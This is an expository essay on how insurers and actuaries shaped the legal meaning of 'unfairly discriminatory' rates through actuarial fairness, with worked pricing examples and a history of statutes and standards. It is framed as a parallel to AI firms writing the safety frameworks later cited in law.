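# How regulated firms shape the technical definitions later used to certify AI safety

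## How insurers price risk and how a technical definition gains legal force

An industry-written metric is a definition, threshold or test drafted by regulated firms, their trade bodies or a profession they mostly employ. Regulators in many fields use such metrics to decide whether a firm has met a legal duty. American insurance has one of the longest records of this practice. State laws forbid "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates, and actuaries, the specialists who estimate insurers' future costs, supplied the usual meaning of that phrase. By their definition, a price is fair if it matches the expected cost of the customer's group. Insurers relied on this idea, called actuarial fairness, in the 1970s and 1980s to oppose laws that would have required equal rates for men and women. Companies that build advanced AI systems now write their own definitions. Their frontier safety frameworks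 state which model capabilities they treat as dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if they find them, and some recent AI laws refer to these documents.

### Pooling, risk classes and adverse selection

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed price. Suppose 1,000 people each face a possible loss of $10,000 in the coming year. Half have a 1% chance of suffering it and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that covers everyone should expect 5 claims from the low-risk people and 15 from the high-risk people, at a total cost of $200,000. A premium of $200 each covers that, leaving aside expenses and profit. Nobody knows who will claim, but if the losses are independent of one another, the total is fairly predictable, and more so as the pool grows. The typical error is four or five claims with 1,000 customers, or about 22% of the expected number, and falls to about 2% with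 100,000 customers.

If everyone pays $200, low-risk customers pay twice their expected cost of $100, and high-risk customers pay two-thirds of their expected cost of $300. This transfer from low-risk to high-risk customers is called a cross-subsidy. If some trait separates the two groups, the insurer can charge them $100 and $300 instead, which is called risk classification. The trait is a rating factor (age, sex and mileage are common ones), and customers who pay the same price because they share the trait form a risk class.

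Insurers price by class because the alternatives are poor. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles*, a 1980 booklet for readers outside the profession, considers two. An insurer could rely on judgment alone, which is sometimes unavoidable, as with a new occupation that has no statistical history. Or it could track each customer's own losses over a long period, which is useless for life insurance because there is no loss until the customer dies. Observing a group of similar people is quicker, but the Academy cautioned that a class average does not predict what will happen to any one member. The data also do not determine the boundaries of the classes, so someone has to choose them. Narrower classes contain more similar people but leave less experience from which to estimate each price. The Academy attributed most of the controversy over risk classification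 to this choice of boundaries.

Insurers also classify customers to avoid losing low-risk people, since customers often know something about their own risk and can leave. If half of the low-risk people in the example decide that $200 is too much, the average expected cost of those who remain rises to about $233. The insurer must raise the premium, more low-risk people leave, and the price climbs towards $300. This spiral results from adverse selection, the tendency of high-risk people to buy more cover and low-risk people to buy less when everyone pays the same price. The Academy cites the assessment societies of the early 1900s, which sold life insurance without distinguishing enough between ages. Younger members found cheaper competitors or went without insurance, and prices kept rising for the older members who stayed.

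*Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) describes a better-documented case, the health plans that Harvard University offered to about 10,000 employees. Until 1994, roughly 20% of them chose the most generous plan, which cost a family $400 to $500 a year more than the alternatives. Harvard then began to contribute the same dollar amount to every plan and left employees to pay the difference. The change applied to half the staff in 1995 and the rest in 1996. Enrolment in the generous plan fell to 15% and then to about 9%. The people who left were on average five years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money in both years, the extra charge passed $2,000, and Harvard and the insurer closed it. Massachusetts, by contrast, paid a fixed percentage of whichever plan a public employee chose, and managed its most generous plan tightly. That plan's share of enrollees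 fell slowly, from about 30% to 27% by 1997.

Adverse selection can destroy a product, and how fast it does so depends on rules that somebody sets. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reports that researchers had found adverse selection in some markets but not in others, and in a few had found the reverse, with lower-risk people buying more cover. It also shows that finer classification can leave more people uninsured. In its example, 10% of the population are men with an expected cost of 20, who would pay up to 30 for insurance. Another 30% are men with an expected cost of 4, who would pay up to 7.50. The remaining 60% are women with an expected cost of 5, who would pay up to 20. At a single price of 6.20, everybody buys. If men and women are priced separately, women pay 5 and men are charged 8, so the low-risk men drop out. With other numbers, a ban on pricing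 by sex does harm, so its effect has to be measured in each market.

The Academy acknowledged that compulsory schemes such as Social Security also control adverse selection, by restricting the buyer's freedom to leave, and that they can put everyone in a single class. Its case for risk classification was about private, voluntary insurance. There, it went directly from an argument about solvency to a conclusion about fairness. Adverse selection arises when prices depart from expected costs, so the Academy reasoned that a classification system built to prevent it will usually yield fair prices, which it described using the legal standard "not unfairly discriminatory". Three decades later the Academy was more guarded. *On Risk Classification* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2011) calls prices in proportion to expected cost "individual equity", sets this beside "social adequacy", the goal of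 cover that most people can afford, and concedes that fairness can mean different things to different people.

### From a legal duty to a certificate

Legislatures tend to write duties in broad words, such as that a rate must not be unfairly discriminatory or that a product must be safe. Someone has to make these words more specific, usually in several steps, before an official can apply them to a particular case. For example, if a law requires ladders to be safe, engineers might define a safe ladder as one that will not collapse under the heaviest person likely to use it. A laboratory measures this by hanging weights from the rungs, and a technical standard sets the load the ladder must bear and for how long. The laboratory then issues a certificate, which may be all an inspector looks at afterward. A ladder that slides on a wet floor can still be certified, because the definition covers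 only collapse.

The same chain is visible in a law on title insurance, which protects property buyers against defects in ownership. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.29.143* (2008) states that rates "shall not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Under the next subsection, a rate meets this requirement if it is an "actuarially sound estimate" of all the costs the insurer can expect from taking on that particular risk. The legislators took this definition almost word for word from Principle 4 of the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988).

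The profession wrote the definition, but Washington's insurance commissioner wrote most of the rules for measurement, thresholds and certification, which appear in the Washington State Legislature's *Title Insurance Rates*. An insurer must support its rates with credible data, preferably from Washington, and account for its expenses under listed headings. One threshold is that profit must correspond to an appropriate rate of return on the insurer's capital. The commissioner's approval serves as the certificate, and since July 2016 no insurer may use a rate without it. The commissioner also listed practices that count as unfair regardless of the insurer's own analysis, including rating plans in which larger policies subsidise smaller ones.

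Small differences of wording in a definition can matter a good deal. Under Washington's law, an actuarially sound rate is not unfairly discriminatory, and on a literal reading no further test is required. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2023), by contrast, premiums are unfairly discriminatory if price differences "fail to equitably reflect differences in expense requirements or expected losses". This rules out rates that depart from cost but, read literally, does not make every rate in line with cost lawful.

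Legislatures leave much of the technical detail to others partly because few legislators could specify how to estimate the cost of a title search, and most of the people who can do so work for insurers or used to. Technical rules also need to be revised more often than statutes are. Washington's commissioner issued or changed the title insurance rules in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014, all under a single 2008 law. Delegation is probably also politically convenient, because a majority can agree to forbid "unfair" discrimination without agreeing on what is unfair, and the dispute then moves to a committee that attracts less attention. The drawback is that whoever writes the definition also decides which harms will be measured.

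The law can attach different consequences to passing the test. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalty if it meets a stated condition. The European Union uses a presumption of conformity, which means that if a product meets a recognised technical standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. To rebut that presumption, the authorities must now produce the evidence themselves.

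A metric works as a regulatory shield when meeting it blocks or ends legal inquiry into a harm that it does not measure. A safe harbour can produce this effect, but so can a less formal cause, such as judges and legislators coming to accept that a price in line with cost leaves nothing further to discuss. The California Code of Regulations' *Standards for Technical or Actuarial Review of Manuals* come close to putting such a shield in writing. A reviewer may not reject an insurance manual on technical or actuarial grounds unless its contents break the insurance code or its analyses fall short of the Casualty Actuarial Society's principles or similar accepted standards. The shield is partial, because a breach of the code remains a ground for rejection, but on technical questions the state has bound its reviewers to standards the profession wrote.

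### The comparison between insurance and AI

The comparison with AI came out of a dispute over algorithmic fairness. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published an early version in February 2019 in *Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*. He wrote that insurers had answered charges of racial and sexual discrimination with statistics, and that their critics lost because they disputed the accuracy of the statistics and not the underlying idea of fairness. Ito credited the argument to research by the historian Caley Horan, and credited Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate researcher in his group, with leading him to it.

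Ochigame then developed this point into a criticism of the technology industry, including Ito. *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, distinguishes three possible responses to a controversial technology: purely voluntary principles, moderate rules that require technical adjustments at little cost to profits, and restrictions or bans. Ochigame wrote that technology firms tend to favour the first two and oppose bans. When San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for laws that would require tests for bias. Large firms may even prefer such laws to having none, because they can afford compliance staff that smaller rivals often cannot. The essay is an insider's account, openly hostile to its subject, and its evidence of motive consists largely of private conversations and emails.

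A month later, Ochigame (2020) argued in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* that computer scientists, lawyers and lobbyists were trying to settle technical definitions of fairness "in advance or in place of regulation", and that insurers had done something similar in the 1970s. When civil rights and feminist activists attacked risk classification as discriminatory, the industry responded with advertisements and campaigns for actuarial fairness, which presented the matter as too technical for the activists to understand. Ochigame cites a parallel from consumer credit in the same decade, when the scorecard seller Fair, Isaac & Company used the language of statistical objectivity to fend off a proposed ban on its product. The company also helped establish statistical scoring as the proper way to show compliance with the law's definition of fairness.

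Appeals to accurate statistics did not always succeed. Ochigame also recounts that life insurers began charging Black customers more in 1881 and defended the practice with mortality figures. In 1884, Julius Chappelle, a Black legislator in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to forbid it. Opponents cited the mortality figures, while Chappelle's side pointed to the future prospects of African Americans. The bill passed, and several other states followed.

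Ochigame contrasts insurers in the 1970s, who equated fairness with accurate prediction, with later computer scientists, who usually treat fairness and usefulness as separate goals that may conflict. An insurer already wants accurate predictions because they protect its profits, so a fairness test that measures only accuracy requires little that the insurer would not do anyway. A separate fairness requirement can restrain a firm because a profitable system can fail it. Researchers separate the two goals more clearly than vendors do, however. Ito describes a company that sold risk scores to criminal courts and answered evidence of racial bias by arguing that its scores were fair because they were accurate. In Ochigame's view, the newer definitions also share a defect with the old one, which is that they leave out the question of whether anyone should use the system at all.

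Scholars have since made the comparison between insurance and machine learning more rigorous. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, revisited the earlier insurance debates and concluded that some algorithmic biases are old problems in a new form. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, matched the concepts one to one. Actuarial fairness corresponds to calibration, which requires that among people with a predicted risk of 3%, about 3% suffer the outcome. Solidarity, the older principle that everyone contributes equally to the pool, corresponds to independence, which requires that predictions not vary with membership of a protected group. All of this work concerns fairness. Extending the comparison to AI safety, where the harm may be a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, requires a further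 argument about who writes the tests and what follows from passing them.

That argument depends on when an industry-written metric protects the firms behind it and when it binds them. Actuarial fairness has done both. Ochigame credits it with defeating federal legislation for unisex rates, meaning prices and benefits that do not differ by sex. But when the Casualty Actuarial Society withdrew its 1988 principles in December 2020, actuaries who worked for regulators and for consumer interests pressed for their return, and the society agreed the following May, according to Insurance Journal (2021). A letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2021) to insurance commissioners quoted a warning that the principles supported state laws requiring rates to be related to risk, and that those laws might come under attack without them.

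## What actuarial fairness measures and what it leaves out

### The formula

Actuaries and economists write the actuarially fair premium as an average. Let L be the amount that an insurer will pay out on a policy in a year, and let X be the rating factors it uses, such as age or mileage. A customer whose factors take the value x then pays

premium(x) = E[L | X = x] + loading

The first term, the expected loss, is the average loss among all customers who share those factors. The loading covers expenses and profit. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) traces the idea of an actuarially fair price to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1963 about the expected loss alone. The Casualty Actuarial Society's 1988 principles, which made the definition part of professional standards, include all of an insurer's expected costs.

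Philosophers often define actuarial fairness for individuals. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, define it as requiring each customer's premium to equal that customer's expected claims, and point out that nobody can check whether a premium meets this requirement. An insurer sees whether a driver crashed, which is largely a matter of luck, and can estimate the probability of a crash only by averaging over a group of drivers. In practice, actuaries therefore apply the test to groups.

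Applied to groups, actuarial fairness is a calibration condition that requires the average premium in each risk class, excluding the loading, to match the average loss. Fröhlich and Williamson proved that any division of customers into non-overlapping classes meets this condition if the insurer charges each class its own average loss. An insurer could put everybody in one class, and calibration would then require only that total premiums cover total claims. It could also keep dividing its customers until it approached what some writers call "segments of one". Both extremes satisfy the formula, as does everything between them, because the formula does not determine which factors belong in X.

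### Three fair prices for one driver

Suppose an insurer covers 100 women and 100 men. Low-mileage drivers cost it an average of $400 a year and high-mileage drivers $800, regardless of sex. Seventy-five of the women and 25 of the men are low-mileage drivers. The average woman therefore costs $500, the average man $700 and the average driver $600.

| Driver | Number | Priced by sex | Priced by mileage | One price for all |
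|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-mileage woman | 75 | $500 | $400 | $600 |
| High-mileage woman | 25 | $500 | $800 | $600 |
| Low-mileage man | 25 | $700 | $400 | $600 |
| High-mileage man | 75 | $700 | $800 | $600 |

Each scheme collects $120,000, exactly the expected cost of the claims, and each is calibrated on its own classes. But a high-mileage woman pays $500 under one scheme, which is the expected cost of claims for a woman, $800 under another, which is the expected cost for a high-mileage driver, and $600 under the third, which is the expected cost for any driver. An official who applied only the formula would have to approve whichever scheme the insurer filed.

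Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and each group gives a different probability. More data can change the estimate without settling it. If half of high-mileage drivers travel mostly at night and cost an average of $1,000, while the other half cost $600, then a high-mileage woman who drives by day has an expected cost of $600. The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, whom Fröhlich and Williamson quote, concluded in 1985 that "No one has a true expected loss".

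Pricing by mileage is better than pricing by sex in one respect. Under mileage pricing, women pay $500 on average and men $700, which matches the average costs of both sexes even though the insurer never asks about sex. Under pricing by sex, low-mileage drivers pay $550 on average but cost $400, while high-mileage drivers pay $650 but cost $800. Plaintiffs in American litigation in the 1980s made a similar argument, according to Barry and Charpentier. But the formula does not require an insurer to find out its customers' mileage, because it tests prices only against the classes the insurer has chosen.

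The same weakness appears in real data. Baumann and Loi fitted a standard pricing model to a public dataset of about 678,000 motor policies, using the car's power and fuel, the driver's age, the region and the local population density, but not the car's age. When they tested the model on policies not used to fit it, premiums for cars less than ten years old were too high relative to claims, a fault that was not obvious until someone checked that group. Adding the car's age as a rating factor removed the gap and made the predictions slightly more accurate.

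Whether one customer subsidises another also depends on the classes used. A high-mileage woman who pays the single price of $600 overpays by $100 if she is classed with women, who cost $500 on average, and so helps to subsidise men. If she is classed with high-mileage drivers, who cost $800 on average, she underpays by $200 and people who drive less subsidise her. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who calls a price a cross-subsidy has already chosen a grouping, usually without saying so.

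Finer classes do not remove the difficulty, because they leave the insurer with fewer claims from which to estimate each price. If every claim costs $10,000 and 8% of high-mileage drivers claim each year, their expected cost is $800 per driver. An insurer that prices its 100 high-mileage drivers together expects eight claims, and one claim more or fewer changes its estimate by $100 per driver. If it prices the 25 women among them separately, it expects two claims, and one extra claim raises the estimate from $800 to $1,200. Larger insurers can use narrower classes, but even they have too few claims if the classes are narrow enough.

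Even good rating factors explain very little about who will claim. Barry and Charpentier describe classification as splitting the variation in losses between customers and the insurer. Customers bear the part that their prices reflect, and the insurer absorbs the rest by pooling. With $10,000 claims, prices based on mileage reflect about 0.7% of the variance in losses, and prices based on sex about 0.2%. The rest comes from luck or from factors that nobody has measured, and the insurer cannot tell how much comes from each.

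Accuracy does not settle which factors insurers should use, so the choice depends on other considerations. Frees and Huang call the choice "a societal one" and describe what tends to influence it. People object less to a factor if the customer controls it, if it causes the loss rather than merely correlating with it, or if everyone passes through it in time, as with age. They object more if it tracks a history of prejudice or discourages useful behaviour. Some American laws, for example, bar insurers from charging victims of domestic violence more, since the victims might otherwise avoid doctors and the police. Custom also matters. Researchers knew by the 1960s that smoking substantially shortened lives, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, and Fröhlich and Williamson attribute the delay to the social acceptability of smoking. The earlier prices, which pooled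 smokers with non-smokers, also satisfied the formula.

### Calibration and equal average premiums

Fröhlich and Williamson connect the rise of solidarity, the main rival to actuarial fairness, to the industrial accidents of the late nineteenth century. The yearly number of accidents was regular, but nobody could predict which workers would be hurt, so equal contributions seemed fair.

Baumann and Loi separate two senses of solidarity. In chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, which happens in all insurance. In risk solidarity, low-risk people also pay part of the cost of high-risk people, and the political dispute is mostly about this. The line between the two depends partly on what the insurer measures. Money that flows from low-mileage to high-mileage drivers looks like the ordinary sharing of luck until the insurer starts to measure mileage, and then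 it looks like a subsidy.

Strict independence, the statistical counterpart of solidarity, requires the same distribution of premiums in each protected group. A weaker form requires only the same average premium. If the groups differ in average cost, no set of prices can satisfy even the weaker form and also be calibrated on those groups. For example, if women cost $500 on average and men $700, calibration requires average premiums of $500 and $700, but independence requires the two averages to be equal. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, cite a more general result, that a premium can satisfy the strict versions of both conditions only if claims are statistically unrelated to the protected trait.

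Independence and calibration conflict only when prices must be calibrated on the same groups whose average premiums are supposed to be equal. The single price of $600 satisfies independence and is calibrated on the one class that the insurer uses. An insurer that defends its prices as the only ones consistent with cost has usually assumed that they must be calibrated on those groups as well.

Independence also differs from a ban on using sex as a rating factor. If the insurer in the example switches from sex to mileage, a man and a woman who drive the same distance pay the same price, but women as a group still pay $500 on average and men $700. The change moves money only within each sex, from people who drive a lot to people who drive little.

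The insurer could close the $200 gap by charging everyone $600. It could also keep pricing by mileage but add $100 to every woman's premium and take $100 off every man's. Each sex would then pay $600 on average and the total would still be $120,000, but a high-mileage woman would pay $900 and a high-mileage man $700, even though their expected costs are the same.

### Why insurers price by expected cost, and when the reasons apply

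Pricing by expected cost protects an insurer when its mix of customers changes. Denuit and colleagues call a premium autocalibrated if the customers who pay any given amount cover their own claims on average. The insurer then does not depend on any of these groups to stay. If it instead charges everyone $600, a rival can attract the low-mileage drivers with an offer of $400 and leave it with drivers who cost more to insure. This is adverse selection, even though the drivers who left remain insured. Barry and Charpentier note that a single rate would be enough without competition, but once one insurer divides its customers more finely, the others must follow or take losses.

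Prices also affect behaviour. Under mileage pricing, a driver who moves from the high to the low class saves $400, which is a reason to drive less. Frees and Huang give similar examples, such as fire insurance discounts for sprinklers and life insurance discounts for non-smokers. Insurance tends to make people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, and prices that reflect risk partly offset this.

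These arguments work well for voluntary, competitive insurance, but the adverse selection argument weakens when cover is compulsory, as the Academy acknowledged. Solvency by itself requires only that total premiums cover total claims, and all three schemes in the example collect the same $120,000. If the law makes every driver buy cover and every insurer charge the same price, low-mileage drivers can't find a cheaper policy elsewhere. Both rules are necessary, because drivers who must buy insurance can still choose the cheapest insurer if prices differ. Even with both rules, insurers have a motive to advertise mainly to low-cost customers, and governments that impose uniform prices often compensate insurers that end up with more expensive customers.

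Even when insurance is compulsory, regulators who hold some customers' prices below cost can make insurers less willing to supply cover. Frees and Huang cite a 1991 study of car insurance in Massachusetts that documented harm from such rules. The argument from incentives also still applies, since a driver who has to buy insurance can still decide how far to drive. But that argument supports pricing only by factors that customers can change, such as mileage, and not by sex.

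Frees and Huang observe that when insurance is mandatory or nearly so, people come to see it less as a commodity and more as a social good. Many countries treat health insurance this way but leave life insurance largely to the market. People who have to buy a product have a stronger claim to a say in how it is priced than people who can decline it.

### The argument for sufficiency

Baumann and Loi defend a cost-based test of fairness for private insurance. They start from the principle that fairness means treating like cases alike, and they take two customers to be alike if their expected costs are the same. When groups differ in average risk, an insurer can equalise average premiums only by charging different prices for the same risk, as in the $900 and $700 example, or by charging everyone the same. Baumann and Loi accept that a single price treats like cases alike, but a company in a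 competitive market cannot sustain one unless the state compels low-risk people to buy. They therefore reject independence as a test for voluntary insurance.

Baumann and Loi also reject separation, a common criterion in research on algorithmic fairness. In insurance, it requires that among people with the same actual claims, the average premium be the same in each group. Mileage pricing fails this test. Among drivers who make no claim in a year, women pay about $497 on average and men about $697, although every price matches the driver's expected cost. Their deeper objection is that people buy insurance so that the unlucky do not have to bear their own losses, and a test that sorts customers by how their luck turned out has little to do with that purpose.

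Baumann and Loi recommend a criterion called sufficiency, under which expected claims should not differ between groups among people who pay the same premium. If men and women each pay $800 but men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice as much cover for their money. Unlike a person's individual risk, the premium is observable, so an auditor can run the test on ordinary claims data. The result is evidence rather than proof, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference.

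In arguing against independence, Baumann and Loi explicitly assume insurance in which nobody is expected to subsidise anyone else's risk. They accept that there may be moral reasons for risk solidarity in health insurance, for example. Their argument therefore does not carry over to compulsory cover, or to any line of insurance where people dispute that assumption.

Sufficiency also gives odd results as a test for unfairness between the sexes in the example. Pricing by sex, the practice that feminist campaigners attacked, passes because no man pays the same premium as any woman, so there is nothing to compare. Charging everyone $600 is the simplest remedy, but it fails because men receive more for their money than women. These results arise because the criterion compares value for money only among people who pay the same price, and does not address why some people pay more than others.

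Denuit and colleagues strengthen sufficiency into multicalibration, which also requires each group's expected claims at each premium to equal that premium. They show that such a premium must generally depend on the sensitive trait, and so conflicts with a law that forbids using it. The exception is when the premium already captures everything the trait reveals about claims, as mileage does by construction in the example, but few real rating factors are likely to do this.

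### Criteria between cost and solidarity

Several papers from 2026 treat actuarial fairness and solidarity as the ends of a scale and examine the trade-offs of pricing between them. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes that the lowest premium among customers who are alike in every non-sensitive respect be at least a fraction α of the highest. At α = 0 there is no limit, and at α = 1 these customers all pay the same. Premiums within each such set of customers must also cover the set's expected losses, and the insurer predicts losses as accurately as it can under these two conditions. If the insurer in the example does not measure mileage, an α of 0.8 gives prices of about $537 for women and $671 for men, compared with $500 and $700 under unrestricted pricing by sex.

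Zhang and colleagues found that a tighter limit reduces pricing accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On simulated claims, the average squared error of the prices barely changed up to α = 0.4, had doubled by 0.6 and was nearly eight times its starting value at 0.99. On American health insurance data with sex as the sensitive trait, it rose by less than 3% up to α = 0.8. A regulator could choose a limit by comparing the error at each α, but the effect of that limit again depends on the choice of factors. If the insurer prices by mileage, men and women in each mileage class already pay the same, so the scheme satisfies even α = 1 and the average gap of $200 between the sexes remains.

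*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) separates three decisions that a single fairness score tends to blur together, namely who shares a class, how to combine the costs within it, and whether to add surcharges in some classes to pay for rebates in others. The paper compares several outcomes, including how far premiums depart from each customer's benchmark cost, how much the mix of protected groups varies between classes, and how much each group gains or loses on average. It proves that the classes can only be made so similar in their mix of groups before some people must pay more or less than their benchmark cost. In the mileage example, the existing split is already at that limit, with women making up 75% of one class and 25% of the other. Equal proportions would require mixing the two kinds of driver, and prices would no longer match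 individual costs.

The paper also shows that an insurer may need extreme prices to match the average costs of protected groups without using the protected trait. Suppose that women cost $500 on average and men $700, for reasons unrelated to mileage, and that the insurer can only sort drivers into two equal-sized classes, one with 55% women and the other with 45%. For each sex to pay its own average cost, the insurer would have to charge drivers in the second class $1,600 each and pay drivers in the first class $400 each to be insured. As the classes become more alike, both the charge and the payment grow without limit. Hansen and colleagues note that a rule against negative premiums can make the target impossible to reach.

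Unlike the original formula, these methods make the trade-offs explicit, but someone must still supply the starting assumptions. Hansen and colleagues take each customer's benchmark cost as given, and Zhang and colleagues do the same with the choice of sensitive traits. In *Melting contestation*, Barry and Charpentier (2023) argue that protected groups gain recognition only through public debate and sometimes litigation, and that mathematical measures of fairness take the outcome of these disputes as given.

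## How the insurers' definition entered statutes and professional standards

### A rule against secret discounts

In 1890 the New York legislature forbade life insurers to favour some "individuals of the same class, and of the same expectation of life" over others. The law targeted secret discounts, as the New York Supreme Court explained a year later in *People v. Formosa*. A jury had convicted William Formosa, an agent in Rochester whose commission on one policy came to 65% of the premium. The court wrote that insurers paid such commissions expecting agents to give part of the money to the customer as a rebate. It blamed this competition for serious losses to the people the policies were meant to protect. The court upheld the conviction and compared the law with a federal act that stopped railways from charging favoured shippers less for the same service.

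In *Gendered Market Devices*, the sociologist Krippner dates the rule to an 1899 New York statute that barred distinctions between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". Some version of the rule survives in state insurance codes. Formosa's case shows that the wording was at least nine years older and that legislators first used it to deal with rebates.

The rule was circular. No two people have exactly the same expectation of life, so the rule's effect depended on what counted as a class. The legislators did not define the term, which left insurers to decide. An insurer could legally price clerks and miners separately or together. It broke the law only if it put two clerks in the same class and charged them different prices.

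According to Krippner, insurers also concluded that it is unfair to charge the same price to people whose expected costs differ. The New York wording does not require this, because it forbids only unequal treatment within a class. The insurers' addition became important in the dispute over unisex rates, because a law that puts men and women in one class at one price breaks the added rule but not the New York one.

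Legislators sometimes explicitly banned discrimination against a particular group. According to Ochigame, New York and other states followed Massachusetts in barring life insurers from charging Black customers more.

Small changes in wording also affected how strict the rule was. In *Rhine v. New York Life Insurance* (1936), a dispute over how an insurer should divide its surplus among policyholders, the New York Court of Appeals quoted a version that protected people of the same class "or" of equal expectation of life. Read literally, this is much stricter than "and", because the insurer must treat two people with the same expectation of life alike even if it puts them in different classes. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Life, accident and health insurance; discrimination and rebating*, has "and" again. It also forbids only "unfair" discrimination, whereas the law of 1890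 forbade any discrimination.

### From life expectancy to cost

These rules are in state law partly because insurers wanted them there. Horan (2011), in *Actuarial Age*, recounts that after the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could regulate insurance, the industry lobbied hard for the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left nearly all regulation to the states. Insurers could then leave a state whose laws they disliked, as 23 companies did when Wisconsin passed reforms in 1958. Horan also cites a study of Illinois from 1961 to 1968, in which people who worked in insurance made up a third of the House insurance committee and 58% of the equivalent Senate subcommittee. One committee member defended this by saying that insurance was "technical as hell" and somebody had to understand it. The figures cover only one state, but they suggest that some of the legislators who wrote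 insurance law knew its vocabulary from their jobs.

In 1955 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, loosened the definition of a class. Krippner describes a report the association commissioned that endorsed "premium grading", the practice of charging a lower rate per dollar of cover on larger policies. One argument for this was that paperwork costs less per dollar of cover on a larger policy. If an insurer spends $20 a year on paperwork for any policy, that comes to $2 per $1,000 of cover on a $10,000 policy, but 40 cents on a $50,000 policy.

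Policy size has no direct connection with how long the customer will live, yet two people of the same age and health could now belong to different classes because one bought more insurance. Krippner concludes that if the size of a policy could define a class, virtually anything could. That is slightly too strong, since an insurer still had to point to some difference in cost. But the standard for defining a class had moved from life expectancy to cost in general, and regulators had approved the change.

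Insurers responded by creating "preferred" policies with lower prices for selected customers. Some people in the industry were alarmed, and one life insurance executive warned that the logic led to a separate class for every policyholder, which would end the sharing of risk. Life insurers also began to price by sex in the mid-1950s, and Krippner thinks the timing was no coincidence. Companies wanted to attract women with a discount for their longer lives, and could recover the money through higher rates on small policies, which women bought more often than men.

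### The profession writes the definition down

The statutes still did not explain what made a class legitimate, and actuaries did so in a series of documents in the 1980s. The American Academy of Actuaries' 1980 statement argued that a classification system designed to prevent adverse selection would usually produce fair prices. The Casualty Actuarial Society's 1988 principles dropped the qualifier "usually". Principle 4 repeated the rating laws' wording and added the society's own test, under which a rate complies if it is a sound estimate of future costs.

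Also in 1988, the profession established the Actuarial Standards Board, which has sole authority to adopt the profession's standards of practice. Members of the American actuarial organisations must follow these standards when they work in the United States, while the 1988 principles are a reference that regulators and others can cite. The board adopted Standard No. 12, on risk classification, in 1989. Its 2005 revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, was still in force at the end of 2025. The revision explains that the original met a need for formal guidance as classification became more complex and "more subject to public scrutiny".

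An appendix to the 2005 text summarises the law as the board understood it. Insurers may classify customers if they follow sound actuarial principles and can tie the classes to past or reasonably expected claims, and this test had changed little in several decades. Some statutes use such language. New York allows life insurers to charge more because of a disability if the law permits the difference and it is "based on sound actuarial principles", according to LegalFix's *NY Ins L § 4224* (2019). A court that wants to know what those principles are will probably consult actuaries, who will refer it to their own standards.

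### What Standard No. 12 counts as fair

The central sentence of the 2005 standard defines rates as "equitable" if differences between them reflect "material differences in expected cost". According to the next sentence, people discussing rates often use "fair" in place of "equitable". The task force added both words after receiving comments on a draft, and explained that it had defined them "in a very limited context" that applied only to rates. That limit is reasonable in a technical document, but a legislator can easily miss it when an insurer says its prices are fair and means only that they meet this definition.

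An actuary can justify a rating factor by showing that costs vary with it, without having to show that the factor causes the cost. The evidence may be statistics, clinical experience or expert opinion, and sometimes an inference is enough. For example, the board says nobody needs to prove that people with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are riskier drivers. The factor should also be objective, so "blindness" is unsuitable but "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is acceptable.

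Insurers cannot assign people at random to different ages or occupations, so many useful factors would fail if proof of cause were required. But not requiring proof also removes the easiest objection to pricing by sex. In the earlier example of 200 drivers, women cost less than men only because they drove less. An insurer that priced by sex could still point to the average difference of $200 and call its rates equitable under Standard No. 12. Actuaries should allow for overlap between factors under the standard, but they need not replace sex with mileage.

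The standard also favours customary practice. Actuaries should consider what is "usual and customary" for the kind of insurance concerned, and they must disclose any significant departure from industry practice, or any limit imposed by law, that they know has a significant impact. If one company dropped sex as a rating factor while its rivals kept it, its actuary might therefore have something to disclose, while the rivals' actuaries would not. The standard also suggests that if prices are gender-neutral, the actuary might separate men from women again to test whether the scheme can survive. This is a sensible check on solvency, but the standard has no matching provision for checking how a scheme that prices by sex affects women.

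Barbara Lautzenheiser, an actuary who had argued the industry's case on unisex rates decades earlier, was one of the ten members of the task force that revised the standard. Krippner quotes a 1976 article in which she warned that the feminist position, taken to its conclusion, would mean applying averages to larger and larger groups. In March 1981 she spoke in a public debate on H.R. 100, the federal bill against sex-based insurance rates, which failed after heavy lobbying by insurers. Her two roles show that the industry's advocates and the people who wrote its standards came from the same small circle. They do not show that she wrote the definition of "equitable", and a separate board had to approve the text. Standard-setters also need experts, and many experts in this field had already taken a side.

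### The proposed revision

In September 2023 the Actuarial Standards Board approved *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a draft replacement for its existing standard, and invited comments until May 2024. Actuaries would need a "rational explanation" of why a factor's link with cost is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but would still not need to show that one causes the other. The draft drops the sentence defining "equitable", although its appendix records the profession's long-held view that actuarially sound rates satisfy the rating laws. The appendix also states that no simple definition conveys the precise meaning of "unfairly discriminatory".

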